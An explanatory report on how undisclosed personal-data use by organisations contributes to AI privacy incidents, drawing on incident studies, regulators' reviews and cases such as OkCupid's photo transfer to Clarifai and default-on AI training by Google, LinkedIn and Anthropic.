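# Undisclosed data use as a cause of AI privacy incidents, and what disclosure rules require

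## What do transparency and informed consent mean when AI uses personal data?

Companies train an AI model with software that processes a very large collection of text, images or records and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its output improves. Much of that material is about real people, and so is much of what people later type into a chatbot or show to a camera. Privacy laws in many countries require organisations to tell people what they do with such information and, for some uses, to get their agreement first.

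Transparency is an organisation's duty to tell people, in terms they can understand, what it does with their data. Informed consent is agreement that someone gives freely to a specific use of their data after learning what that use is. An organisation can tell people how it uses their data without asking for their consent. Neglecting transparency and consent sometimes leads to an AI privacy incident, a reported event in which an AI system, or the collection of data for one, harmed people's privacy or put it at risk.

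### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law. Personal data is any information about an identified or identifiable living person. This includes a home address and, according to the European Commission's *Data protection explained*, a cookie ID or a symbol that a hospital uses to identify a patient. Data with the name removed is still personal if someone could work out who the person is.

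The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and it must make the required disclosures to people. In the Commission's example, a brewery hires a payroll company. The brewery is the controller because it decides whom to pay and when, while the payroll company follows its instructions. For someone using ChatGPT in France, the controller is OpenAI Ireland Limited, which is named near the end of the August version of OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026). That policy is a privacy notice, a statement in which an organisation tells people what it does with their data.

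In Europe, telling people is not enough to make a use lawful. The controller also needs a legal basis, one of a short list of grounds the law accepts for using personal data. A shop that passes a customer's address to a courier relies on its contract with the customer. A hospital that asks a patient whether it may use her scans in a named research project relies on consent. A bank that analyses card payments to catch fraud can often rely on legitimate interests, a ground that needs no consent but requires the organisation to weigh its own interest against the rights of the people concerned.

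Opt-in and opt-out describe what happens if a person does nothing. Under opt-in, the organisation doesn't use the data until the person agrees, as when a newspaper sends its newsletter only to readers who ticked a box. Under opt-out, it uses the data until the person objects. Chatbots mostly use opt-out. Jennifer King and colleagues found in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) that all the American developers they examined train on users' chats by default, and that some offer no way to opt out.

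Secondary use means using data for a purpose other than the one for which the organisation collected it. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2024) describe one case in *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks*, which sorts reported incidents by kind of privacy risk. People had uploaded photos to the dating site OkCupid to find a partner. Clarifai, an AI startup, used those photos to build a service that estimates the age, sex and race of faces.

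### Not told, not asked, or not understood

People who complain that a company used their data "without consent" may mean any of three quite different things.

Sometimes nobody tells people that their data is being used. In 2022 an artist in California found photos from a medical record she had thought was private in a dataset that the German non-profit LAION had released for training image models. Lee and colleagues report that she suspected someone had stolen the photos from her late doctor's files and that they had ended up online, where scraping (the automated copying of large amounts of material from websites) collected them. No one notified her at any stage, so she could not object until she found the photos herself.

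Companies sometimes disclose how they use personal data without asking for consent. OpenAI says in its European policy that it trains models on what users share if the training setting is on, and it gives legitimate interests as the legal basis. Users who read the policy know about the training and can switch it off, but OpenAI does not ask for their consent. The lack of consent does not by itself make the training unlawful, but OpenAI's interest has to outweigh the users' rights, and a regulator may weigh the two differently than OpenAI does.

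Sometimes a company discloses how it will use personal data and asks for consent, but people agree without understanding. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026), a comparison of five chatbot services, describes how Anthropic changed its terms in September 2025. Until then, the company had not trained on consumer chats unless users sent feedback. Existing users now had to go through a screen accepting new terms, with a training switch that stayed on unless they turned it off. Leaving it on also allowed Anthropic to keep their chats in its back-end systems for up to five years instead of 30 days, unless they deleted the chats. Someone who clicked "accept" to get back to work had formally been informed and made a choice, but Christakis thinks many users may have missed that the choice also affected storage. European law sets conditions for valid consent that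 a click alone may not meet.

These failures need different remedies. A new paragraph in a privacy notice helps people who would otherwise not know about the data use, if it reaches them. It does nothing for people who object to the default, and it may make things worse for people who already find the notice too long. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) seems right to treat disclosure as a necessary first step that protects nobody unless privacy law also attaches further requirements to it.

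The distinction also affects how to interpret evidence about incidents. Lee and colleagues use the label "exclusion" for a failure to give people notice and control over the use of their data, so an incident with that label may involve secrecy, a lack of choice, or both. They define secondary use by the lack of consent, so it can include reuse that a company openly announced.

### One message, followed through a chatbot

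Suppose a man in France with a free ChatGPT account types, "My sister Claire has Huntington's disease. Does she have to tell her employer?" He has supplied personal data about both himself, through his account, and Claire, through her diagnosis. Health data is among the kinds of personal data that European law protects most strictly.

He probably hasn't violated the GDPR. The European Commission explains that the regulation does not apply to individuals handling data for purely personal reasons. That exemption doesn't cover the company that receives the message.

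OpenAI stores the message and first uses it to answer Claire's brother. It gives its contract with him as the legal basis for answering. The chat stays in his account until he deletes it. OpenAI then removes it within 30 days, with exceptions for safety, legal duties and material it has already stripped of identifiers for training. He needs to know who holds the message, for what purpose and for how long. Claire, who is not a party to his contract, would need to know that a company she may never have dealt with now has her diagnosis.

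Next, a person may read the message. All five services that Christakis compared (ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek) reserve the right to have humans look at conversations, for example to check quality or investigate misuse. Google (2025) gives the plainest warning. In its notice for the Gemini chatbot, it tells users that human reviewers, some from outside companies, read and annotate chats, and asks them not to enter anything confidential. Google disconnects the chat from the user's account before reviewers see it, which gives the brother some protection, but Claire's name remains in the text of the message. Google may also keep a reviewed chat for up to three years, even if the user deletes his own copy. The brother ought to hear all this before he types, because afterwards he has no practical way to find out whether a reviewer picked his chat. Claire would need to know that strangers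 may read about her illness.

OpenAI may then use the message for training. Claire's brother must know that training is on by default and where to turn it off. He must also know that, even if he opts out, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation if he clicks the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer, an exception that is easy to miss. Claire would need to know that her diagnosis could become training material and have some way to object, but the switch is in her brother's account settings.

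OpenAI also passes data to vendors that provide hosting, cloud computing, customer support and safety services, and they may use it only for the work OpenAI gives them. If the brother uses a search or shopping feature run by an outside partner, the partner's own terms govern the data it receives. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) adds marketing partners that are not service providers. They receive "limited information" so that OpenAI can promote its products elsewhere. Christakis accepts that all five companies' promises not to sell user data are genuine, but notes that users usually can't tell which vendors see readable conversations. The brother needs to know at least the types of recipient and what each may do with the text, and Claire would need to know the same if she wanted to ask any of them to delete it.

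Advertising is the last case, and the answer depends on the country. Under its August 2026 policy for Europe, OpenAI asks users of the free and Go tiers for consent before it draws on their past chats to personalise ads. Users who decline can choose generic ads, which rely on legitimate interests and still use the context of the current chat, or an ad-free version with tighter usage limits. In the American test that began in February 2026, personalisation was on by default. Claire's brother would therefore have to opt in before his sentence about her could be used to personalise his ads in Lyon, while in Ohio it could be used unless he opted out.

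The harm here is limited because OpenAI gives advertisers only aggregate figures, such as views and clicks, and in the American test it kept ads away from sensitive or regulated topics, which may well include a message about Huntington's. The brother still needs to know that his conversations can influence which ads he sees, and Claire would need to know that her illness could be part of the context used to choose them.

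Claire never sees a notice. OpenAI shows its notices and settings to the account holder, who cannot give informed consent for her. This is hard to fix because the company has her first name and diagnosis but no contact address, and it would have to collect more data about her to find her.

### What AI adds to an old problem

Long before chatbots, people left privacy notices unread and companies resold customer lists without saying so. AI makes honest disclosure harder in ways that better-written notices can only partly fix.

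Companies keep finding new uses for data after people hand it over. The June 4 version of OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) did not list advertising among the uses of personal data, but by August 24 the policy did. A European who read the whole policy in June could not have learned from it that their chats might later help select ads. The August policy refers to "past chats" and gives no starting date. OpenAI asks for consent before the new use begins, so users can decide again. People whose data is already in a public dataset seldom get that chance. In 2019, IBM released annotations of a million facial images for research on fairness in face recognition, not for commercial purposes. Lee and colleagues report that Amazon and Microsoft were later accused of using them to make their own products more accurate.

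*Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) takes this worry further. It argues that a writer who agrees to let her work into a training set cannot learn how elements of her style will appear in future output, because even the system's designers can't predict it. If so, no notice can make her consent properly specific or informed. This argument is persuasive for general-purpose models, but much less so for a hospital that trains a model to find tumours in one kind of scan, since the hospital can describe that use quite exactly.

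Personal data is also hard to delete once a model has been trained on it. A company can erase a person's row in a customer database, but a trained model has no such row because what it learned is spread across its parameters. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) distinguishes this kind of retention, which the developer controls, from "memory" features that carry a user's earlier input into later chats, typically with the user's consent. Claire's brother can delete a stored memory. He can also opt out of training to keep new chats from being used, but Christakis points out that this cannot reliably undo the influence of chats the model has already learned from. A notice that arrives after training therefore gives users almost no control, even if it is complete and clear.

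A chatbot can repeat personal data it was trained on. Lee Luda, a chatbot trained on real text conversations, exposed the names, nicknames and home addresses of people in them. The danger to any one person looks smaller with the big consumer chatbots. Researchers have extracted long passages of famous novels from such models, but they could start from a known opening line, and an outsider looking for Claire's diagnosis would normally have nothing like that. Christakis finds few publicly documented cases of these services repeating identifiable private chats. Still, a company that writes "you can delete your data" without mentioning the trained model gives people a wrong idea of what deletion does.

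Finally, AI systems infer facts that nobody supplied. In 2018 Argentina's government deployed a model that predicted teenage pregnancy in low-income areas from a girl's first name, last name and address. A startup scanned thousands of social media posts to rate how likely a babysitter was to bully or abuse drugs. Privacy notices usually list the data an organisation collects, and someone who reads "name and address" has no reason to expect a prediction about pregnancy. The inference may also be wrong, which makes it even harder for the person to anticipate.

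The message about Claire would also allow such an inference, even though her brother typed nothing about his own health. Huntington's is hereditary, so the brother of someone with the disease has a roughly even chance of carrying the gene.

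## Is non-disclosure the most common organisational cause of AI privacy incidents?

Non-disclosure is probably the most common organisational cause of the AI privacy incidents that become public. The main evidence is *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (Hadan, Mogavi and colleagues, 2025), which examined 202 reports of AI incidents and recorded what had caused each one. The most common cause, found in 81 of them (40%), was an organisation's failure to inform people adequately about the use of their data or to get their consent.

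These figures (81 of 202 incidents) don't show that non-disclosure causes 40% of AI privacy incidents. The 202 incidents include many deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of real people. The 81 may include cases where people knew about the use but had no say in it. The sample also includes only incidents that somebody noticed.

### How Hadan and colleagues counted

The reports came from the AIAAIC repository, a large public collection of AI incidents and controversies that outsiders can contribute to and journalism professionals curate. In September 2024 the researchers downloaded 622 reports of events from 2023 and 2024. They kept the 210 that the repository had labelled as privacy issues (126) or ethical issues (84), removed 11 duplicates, and added 6 reports that appeared over the following weeks. They then dropped 3 that described an AI system without any verified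 harm, risk or public concern, which left 202. An incident could qualify without proven harm if it posed a risk and had either caused significant public concern or led to a formal investigation.

Two researchers then read the reports line by line. They used a random 33 to draw up a list of codes, or short labels, for details such as the type of incident, its cause and the party responsible. Over the next five weeks they worked through the rest in batches of about 34. Each coded the batch alone, then they met to settle disagreements and adjust the list. They could give one incident several causes. They don't report how often they disagreed before discussion, so it is hard to tell how far the results depend on who did the coding. They acknowledge that their own expertise, which includes deceptive design and computer privacy, may have influenced their reading.

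The counts here come from the April 2025 preprint. Hadan and colleagues revised the paper that September and published it in the *International Journal of Human-Computer Interaction*. The revised paper still covers 202 incidents, but the detailed counts may have changed. Some percentages in the preprint contradict each other. For example, the 22 incidents with "poor business ethics" as a cause are 3% of the sample in the main text but 11% in a table at the back. The correct figure is 11%, and the percentages below are calculated from the counts.

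### What they found

Organisational causes are the policies, practices and decisions of the organisations that build, use or oversee AI systems. They appear in 117 of the 202 incidents, or 58%. Human causes, mostly deliberate misuse, appear in 69, and technical faults in 25. Developers had built a harmful function into the system in 10 cases, and governments contributed to 8. Another 15 reports gave no cause.

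| Organisational cause | Incidents | Share of all 202 |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of informed consent or transparency | 81 | 40% |
| Legal non-compliance | 32 | 16% |
| Poor business ethics | 22 | 11% |
| Platforms without an effective policy on AI content | 12 | 6% |
| Weak data protection | 6 | 3% |
| Vague policy information | 6 | 3% |
| No fail-safe measures | 4 | 2% |

Lack of consent or transparency was a factor in 69% of the incidents with an organisational cause. It was also the most common cause in the whole study, followed by people's abuse of AI tools, with 54 incidents.

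The six cases of vague policies closely resemble the 81 non-disclosure cases. In one, Adobe worded its updated terms of service so broadly that users worried the company could access their confidential projects. In another, a chatbot company promised never to share conversations with advertisers and then sold them data on users' behaviour, which is more serious than vague wording. The researchers cite at least one case, a confusing change to a video conferencing platform's terms, under both headings, so adding the vague policies would bring the total to 86 at most.

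The problem is concentrated in secondary use, the reuse of data for a new purpose. The researchers found 28 incidents of secondary use for training AI models, and lack of consent or transparency was a cause in 25 of them. LinkedIn, for example, trained its own AI on users' data without informing them. In another 32 incidents, an organisation used existing data to run an AI feature, and the same cause was present in 24. In one of these, a regional police office quietly tested analytics software on real citizens' data without realising that the software could link several databases and reveal far more than the test required.

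Those two types account for at most 49 of the 81 incidents. Others involve surveillance that people didn't know about, such as British police forces' use of the face search engine PimEyes. AI developers and their partners were responsible for 38 incidents. In the other 43, the researchers held someone else responsible or couldn't tell who was responsible, so the problem isn't limited to the companies that make the models.

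Most of the 81 incidents also have no recorded breach of law. Legal non-compliance was a cause in only 32 incidents in the whole study, so in at least 49 of the 81, an organisation failed to inform or ask people but the researchers recorded no violation. Meta's training on the public photos and posts of Australian Facebook and Instagram users shows how this can happen. Hadan and colleagues cite it as an example of missing notice and consent, and again when discussing countries whose weak laws make it hard for users to opt out.

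The 49 were not necessarily lawful. The researchers worked from incident reports, and a report written during a scandal can't include a regulator's later ruling. Still, the figure suggests that stricter enforcement of existing law would reach only some of these cases, unless many turn out to be violations that nobody had yet established.

### What the biggest category covers

The label "lack of informed consent and transparency" covers both failing to tell people how their data is used and failing to get their consent. It applies to an organisation that trains on people's posts in secret and, it seems, to one that announces the training but opts everyone in by default. The definition refers to users who were "not adequately informed", but many of the examples concern missing consent. Six of the 28 training incidents involved dark patterns, which are designs that steer people into sharing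 more than they intended, such as automatic enrolment in AI training. Some of those users could have found out about the training by checking their settings.

The preprint doesn't report how many of the 81 incidents would remain if the label covered only non-disclosure, but non-disclosure would probably still be the most common organisational cause. The next organisational cause has 32 incidents, so non-disclosure would need only 33 to stay ahead. That looks easy to reach, because many of the cases the researchers describe involve organisations that told people nothing. It is less certain that non-disclosure would reach the 55 incidents needed to stay ahead of the abuse of AI tools.

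Splitting the label would create a competing category, though, which is missing consent. Someone who doesn't know about a use of their data can't have given informed consent to it, so every undisclosed use also lacks consent. Missing consent would then be at least as common as missing information, and probably more common. Whether that counts against the claim depends on whether the organisation needed consent. In Europe it often doesn't, whereas the duty to inform people applies much more widely.

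The figures for secondary use are also somewhat circular. People usually complain about the reuse of their data because nobody told or asked them. If that is why the repository records an event as a privacy issue, it isn't surprising that 25 of 28 such incidents have lack of consent or transparency as a cause, since the incident and its cause are nearly the same thing. The cause of a data breach, such as a weak password, is a separate fact that somebody has to find out.

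An incident can also have more than one cause, so the seven organisational causes add up to 163 across 117 incidents. The Dutch regulator fined Clearview AI, which built a face recognition database from photos on the internet, and the case is an example of both missing consent and legal non-compliance. Non-disclosure should therefore not be treated as the only cause of the 81 incidents counted under it.

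The coding also does not show that disclosure would have prevented the harm. Employees of Amazon's home security company Ring had unrestricted access to customers' private videos, and some watched women in their bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers cite the case as an example of both undisclosed data practices and malicious employees. Disclosing the employees' access might have put off some buyers, but restricting it would have protected all of them.

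### Which incidents get counted

Incident databases differ in what they count. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions. AIAAIC includes events that become public and cause harm or could cause it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) requires actual harm, although a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights is enough. Hadan and colleagues found concrete harm in 90 of their 202 incidents. The OECD's definition would probably exclude some cases of undisclosed training because nobody had shown an injury or a violation, so non-disclosure might well account for a smaller share of incidents.

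The requirement that an event become public matters even more. Victims and members of the public helped reveal 76 of the 202 incidents, the media 49, and police, courts or regulators 46. AI developers, organisations using AI and the holders of large databases together disclosed only 13.

Outsiders can see some causes much better than others. Anyone can read a privacy notice and find that it doesn't mention AI training, but hardly anyone outside a company can see that it skipped a risk assessment or gave too many employees access to a database. Hadan and colleagues concede that they can't reconstruct how organisations reached their decisions, and that attacks on a company's systems are underrepresented for the same reason. This difference in visibility probably inflates the share of incidents attributed to non-disclosure. But data use that stays secret never enters the repository, which lowers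 that share, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) also names reporting bias as a key limitation of research on reported incidents, but defends using them to test how well a classification of risks fits. That seems right, because a few hundred reports can give a good idea of what kinds of things go wrong, but are a poor basis for estimating how often each kind happens.

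The repository's labels add to the uncertainty. Hadan and colleagues checked 20 random reports from among those without a privacy or ethics label, and 12 met the study's definitions. If the same rate held for all 412 unlabelled reports, the study left out about 250 relevant incidents, more than it included. With a sample of only 20, the real number could be much lower or higher. The researchers saw familiar patterns in the 12 and took this as a sign that they had enough data. This suggests that their list of categories is fairly complete, but the share of missing incidents that involve a lack of consent or transparency could still differ from the 40% found among the included ones.

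Deepfakes distort the result in the other direction. Fake or non-consensual imagery and impersonation is the largest type of incident in the study, with 78 cases, 48 of them caused by people abusing AI tools. When pupils make nude pictures of their classmates, no organisation has failed to disclose anything to the victims. Without these 78 cases, 124 incidents remain, and lack of consent or transparency could account for up to 65% of them. The true share must be a little lower, because at least one of the 81 cases put down to that cause was a deepfake. In that case, a travel company put an AI likeness of a professional model in an advertisement without her consent.

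The sample also includes incidents that have little to do with privacy, because Hadan and colleagues chose not to separate privacy from ethics, which they considered closely intertwined. One is South Korea's plan for AI textbooks, which more than 56,000 parents opposed because they worried about their children's development. The 40% figure is therefore more likely to be too low than too high for incidents strictly about organisations' use of personal data.

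Incidents also differ greatly in size. Meta's training on its Australian users' posts counts as one incident, and so does one man's harassment of a professor with fake nude images. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem that the field has no agreed way to count harm that one system spreads across many people, or a failure that keeps recurring. Counting affected people instead of reports would probably move undisclosed training much further up the list, because it tends to involve whole user bases, though the harm to each person would often be smaller.

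A database entry is also not a legal finding. In July 2026 the French medical booking platform Doctolib started an AI research project with health data from users and their relatives, after replacing direct identifiers with codes. It included users by default but let them opt out. The AI-written summary in the OECD's *Doctolib Uses Patient Health Data for AI Research Without Explicit Consent* (2026), an entry in its public incident monitor, calls this a violation of applicable law. The entry cites no ruling, and the OECD warns against reporting the monitor's contents as its official view. Under Hadan and colleagues' scheme the case would almost certainly count as a lack of consent or transparency, even though the opt-out suggests that Doctolib told its users something.

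### Two other counts

Lee and colleagues analysed a larger set of 321 incidents from 2012 to 2023. They started with 364 AIAAIC cases that had a privacy label, and two coders kept the 310 that involved an AI system in real use and a risk to users' privacy. The researchers then checked a random tenth of the unlabelled cases, 69 in all, and found 11 more. This sample is cleaner for this question because they excluded cases that were only about issues such as bias or copyright.

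However, they sorted incidents by the risk to people, not by why the organisation had let them happen. Two of their twelve categories, secondary use and exclusion, are relevant here. The researchers regard both as old risks that AI makes worse because it needs so much data. Neither category is a count of non-disclosure, since both can include uses that people knew about. The two studies also aren't independent. Both rely on the same repository and cover roughly the first eight months of 2023, so some incidents probably appear in each.

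Lee and colleagues tested how complete the AIAAIC repository is. They drew 50 cases that mention privacy from another collection, the AI Incident Database, and judged 30 of them to be relevant. AIAAIC included 17 of those and lacked 13. The missing cases were of familiar kinds, such as surveillance and data breaches, but their number shows that the repository is far from complete.

A more independent check comes from Ireland, where many of the world's largest technology companies have their European headquarters. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes the Irish regulator's reviews of AI products between 2021 and 2025. In these reviews, which are voluntary and separate from formal inquiries, a company submits a product before launch. The regulator's supervisors then look for data protection problems and recommend changes while the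 design can still be altered cheaply.

Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, writes that the regulator's supervisors dealt with about 180 AI products and services and read thousands of pages of briefings and risk assessments. She reports that 72% of their "decisions" involved transparency issues. The word is a little misleading, since the supervisors were advising companies and the regulator's own charts count the issues cited in its recommendations. The two main areas of focus were transparency and whether companies could rely on legitimate interests to train AI. The regulator also discusses the right to object, the amount of data companies collect, children and automated decisions.

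This doesn't mean that 72% of the products were headed for an incident, since a recommendation might ask a company only to move a notice to a more visible place. The supervisors could also find fault with transparency in nearly every review, because any product that uses personal data needs some explanation to users, whereas advice about children is relevant only to some products. The companies were also large and willing to show a regulator their plans, so smaller or less cooperative ones may do worse.

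The Irish figure is valuable because its weaknesses are very different from those of the AIAAIC repository. The regulator saw confidential documents about products that hadn't been launched, so neither public outrage nor journalists' interest decided what it looked at, yet it still found transparency problems repeatedly. Together with the 81 incidents, this makes it hard to argue that non-disclosure only seems common because it attracts headlines.

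The Irish evidence is also likely to grow. Linkomies, in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report on its approach*, reports that AI already made up a quarter of the Data Protection Commission's dealings with controllers before that report came out. The Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (December 4, 2026) describes recent discussions with global technology companies about AI agents and model training.

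Some of the companies in the reviews deliberately withheld information for reasons they believed were legitimate. A company that uses AI to detect fraud, for example, may fear that criminals will evade the system once they learn that it exists or how it works. Woollacott reports that the regulator acknowledged this danger but told companies that they must still inform people beforehand, even if they also inform them afterwards.

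## How do organisations come to use people's data for AI without telling them?

Companies can have a reason to keep data use secret, as with fraud detection, but undisclosed use can also result from ordinary business decisions. Executives may do a favour for a firm they have invested in, a company may rewrite its terms to cover data it already holds, or a clinic may start using a recording tool without telling patients. The emails and meetings behind such decisions rarely become public, so companies' motives are much harder to establish than their actions.

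### An informal transfer: OkCupid and Clarifai

The dating site OkCupid is a partial exception, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, went to court to get internal documents about the site's dealings with Clarifai. Clarifai is the startup that used OkCupid members' photos to build face analysis software.

Four friends founded OkCupid in 2001, and the dating company Match bought it ten years later. One founder stayed on as president of Humor Rainbow, which operates the site, and another became chief executive of Match Group, LLC. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*, each of the founders had invested in Clarifai.

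In September 2014, Clarifai's founder, Matthew Zeiler, emailed Maxwell Krohn, a co-founder of OkCupid, to say that Clarifai was collecting data and that "OKCupid must have a HUGE amount of awesome data for this". The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* quotes the email from court documents.

OkCupid then gave Clarifai access to nearly three million user photos, along with the users' demographic and location data. The FTC alleges that Humor Rainbow's president and its chief technology officer were directly involved. The two companies signed no contract, and OkCupid set no limits on what Clarifai could do with the photos. Clarifai paid nothing and did no work in return.

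In its privacy notice, OkCupid had promised to share personal data only with service providers, business partners and other companies in its group, or where the law required it. Before sharing data with anyone else, it would inform users and let them opt out. Clarifai fitted none of the permitted categories, yet OkCupid did not tell its users about the sharing. Users who had read the notice carefully were therefore worse informed than those who had never read it, and clearer wording would only have made the promise more convincing.

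The New York Times reported on the photos in 2019. The FTC alleges that executives at Match and OkCupid knew the story was coming and prepared a statement disavowing any help to Clarifai. When users asked, OkCupid told them that "any implication that OkCupid released users' information" to Clarifai was false.

The FTC opened an investigation after the article and demanded documents in March 2020. According to the National Law Review (2022), the agency complained that Match was withholding almost every relevant internal message by claiming legal privilege, which protects confidential communication with lawyers. The FTC asked a federal court to enforce its demand and won.

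On March 30, 2026, more than eleven years after the transfer, the FTC accused OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas of deceiving users and published a proposed settlement. PPC Land's *OkCupid gave nearly 3 million user photos to a facial recognition startup* reports that the companies neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The FTC's account of the founders' motives and of the later denials therefore remains an allegation. There is little doubt that the transfer happened, since Clarifai has confirmed that it had the photos and deleted them.

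The settlement forbids both companies to misrepresent how they collect, use and share personal data, or what their privacy settings do. The order would last for 20 years, and for the first ten the companies would have to keep records and report certain changes in their business to the FTC. They pay no fine because the FTC can't impose one for this type of violation. The law firm Venable notes in *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) that, unlike many earlier privacy settlements, this one doesn't require an ongoing compliance programme or any notice to users, so OkCupid still doesn't have to tell the people in the photos what happened to the photos.

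Clarifai certified to the FTC on April 7, 2026 that it had deleted the photos. Nine days later, it told Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office that it had also deleted any models trained on them and had not shared the data with anyone else. The FTC didn't accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing. The Next Web notes that the company hasn't disclosed how long the models were in use.

### Changed terms and training by default

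OkCupid broke the promises in its notice. A company can avoid breaking its promises by changing its notice first, but users who don't reread the notice may be no better informed than OkCupid's users were.

In March 2023 the video conferencing company Zoom changed its terms to give itself broad rights over customer data, with AI training among the listed purposes. The change attracted little attention until August, when users found the passage and protested. Zoom revised the terms twice that month, finally promising not to train AI on customers' audio, video or chats. The episode didn't establish that Zoom had trained a model on anyone's private meetings. Bloomberg Government's *Privacy, AI Fears Jolt Companies to Rewrite Legal Terms of Use* names Zoom, LinkedIn and eBay as companies that learned from such protests how much wording matters.

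Google made a larger change in the summer of 2026. Until then, one setting, Web & App Activity, controlled whether Google saved people's searches and personalised its services. Google moved seven services (Search, Maps, Shopping, Flights, Hotels, Translate and News) to a new setting, Search Services History, and began using the saved data to train AI. Besides typed searches, the data includes users' general locations, the AI's answers, and the photos, videos, audio and files that users upload, according to Smith's *Google Is Using Your Search Data To Train AI* (2026). The new setting was on by default for everyone who hadn't already switched off the old one, according to Tom's Guide's *Google wants to train its AI on your search history*.

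Google emailed its users about using their searches to train AI, but the message opened with an offer of "even more control over saved history and personalized recommendations". Smalley (2026), in *Google to stop blocking search history*, reports that the subject line didn't mention AI and that many recipients missed the email. Those who noticed it could keep their searches out of training only by giving up their saved search history.

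On November 30, after months of criticism, Google announced a separate switch for AI training (*We're rolling out a new model training control for Search Services History*, 2026). The switch, which is rolling out over the coming months, lets people keep their history and refuse the training. Google gave no reason for the change. The announcement names only Search, Maps and Shopping, and Smalley finds it unclear whether the switch covers the other four services.

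Google's safeguards may well reduce the danger to individuals. The company disconnects the data from people's accounts, as it does with Gemini chats, and says it filters out a broad range of identifying or sensitive details and asks permission before human reviewers see uploaded media. But these measures don't make users aware of the training, so people who missed the email and kept using Maps were no better informed than if Google had never sent it.

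Changing the terms is especially hard on people whose data is old. In 2025 LinkedIn announced that from November 3 it would train AI by default on European members' profiles and public posts. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that LinkedIn planned to use data going back to 2003. Someone who joined that year had no reason to expect their job history to be used to train a text generator. In February 2024 the FTC had warned companies that retroactively changing a privacy policy to cover old data could be "unfair or deceptive", according to The Star's *When the terms of service change to make way for AI training* (2024).

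LinkedIn changed parts of its plan after recommendations from the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC, 2025). According to the regulator's November 2025 statement, LinkedIn improved its notices, used fewer types of data from a shorter period, strengthened measures to keep out under-18s' data, and added filters for sensitive content such as trade union posts. The regulator stressed that it had neither approved the training nor found it compliant, but it saw no need for further intervention at that point.

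LinkedIn's setting allowing the use of members' data for AI stayed on by default. Luxembourg's regulator, the CNPD, advised members in *LinkedIn and your data* (2025) to object before November 3, because the AI could not unlearn their data afterwards.

Companies and outsiders may describe the same default in opposite terms. In its summary of *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), Anthropic tells users of its chatbot Claude that they "can now opt in" to training. Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes in companies' terms, recorded the same update as a move to opt-out in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. "Opt-out" is more accurate for existing users, since their switch was already on. Still, they had to go through a screen that showed the switch, which is harder to miss than an email about "control".

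### Tools whose supplier keeps the data

When an organisation buys an AI tool, a second company gains access to the data, and each can assume the other has informed people. An AI note-taker, for example, records a conversation, sends the audio to the supplier's servers and returns a transcript or summary. The buyer may think the supplier has dealt with privacy, while the supplier's terms may make the buyer responsible for informing everyone in the room. The people being recorded have no contract with the supplier and may never have heard of it.

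In *Brewer v. Otter.ai*, filed in a federal court in California in August 2025, a man without an Otter account alleges that the company's note-taker for online meetings recorded a video meeting he attended. He also alleges that Otter trains its speech recognition on such recordings without the consent of people like him, and leaves its customers to obtain any permission from the other participants.

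Those are one side's claims. Otter's privacy policy mentioned that the company trained on recordings after removing identifying details, so account holders could have read about it. The dispute is about the other people in the meeting, who had no reason to look up the policy, and about whether removing identifiers from a recorded voice protects them enough.

In a second complaint, *Saucedo v. Sharp HealthCare*, filed in San Diego in November 2025, a patient alleges that his healthcare provider recorded an appointment with Abridge's note-taking tool without asking him. He says he found out from his medical record, which stated that he had agreed. If he is right, the false entry would be more serious than forgetting to tell him about the recording, because it would mislead anyone who later checked whether patients had consented. The complaint alone doesn't establish that this happened or, if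 it did, whether such entries were a habit or a single mistake.

Reuse by suppliers is easier to document when they announce it themselves. Atlassian, which makes workplace software, changed its terms on August 17, 2026 to let it use customers' data to improve its products and AI. The change initially covers the project tool Jira, the shared workspace Confluence and the help desk tool Jira Service Management. The Stack's *Atlassian to train AI on data from all but its top-paying users* reports that the company collects some of the data by default and that only its highest-paying customers can opt out. Atlassian promises to retrain its models if a customer opts out.

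Atlassian gave the controls to its customers' administrators. An employee who explains a sick colleague's absence in Confluence doesn't manage those settings, and neither does a member of the public who writes to a company's help desk. Both depend on the customer to tell them how Atlassian uses their data. Some customers will have done so, and the announcement doesn't show that the others failed to. But this arrangement leaves thousands of companies with the duty to explain Atlassian's data use, and they gain little from explaining it.

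### Why it keeps happening

One well-supported explanation is that reusing data a company already holds is cheap. Clarifai obtained nearly three million photos with an email, and LinkedIn could draw on two decades of profiles without collecting anything new. The data is also useful. In April 2026 GitHub, which hosts software projects, began to train on what people type into its coding assistant Copilot unless they opt out. The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models* reports that GitHub's chief product officer, Mario Rodriguez, gave the reason openly: data from real use improves the models, and in internal tests with data from Microsoft employees, users accepted more of Copilot's suggestions.

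That explains why companies want the data, but not why they fail to tell people. The link between the two is an inference, though a plausible one in OkCupid's case. A sale would have required a contract, and whoever drafted it might have compared it with the privacy notice. The founders gave the photos away, so nobody had to draft a contract.

Companies also have reason to expect less data if they ask first. In two online experiments reported in *Defaults, Framing and Privacy* (2002), Johnson, Bellman and Lohse showed that the default strongly affects how many people agree to further contact from a website. If the same holds for AI training, as it probably does, a company that switches from opt-out to opt-in will lose much of its data even if its users' views on privacy stay the same.

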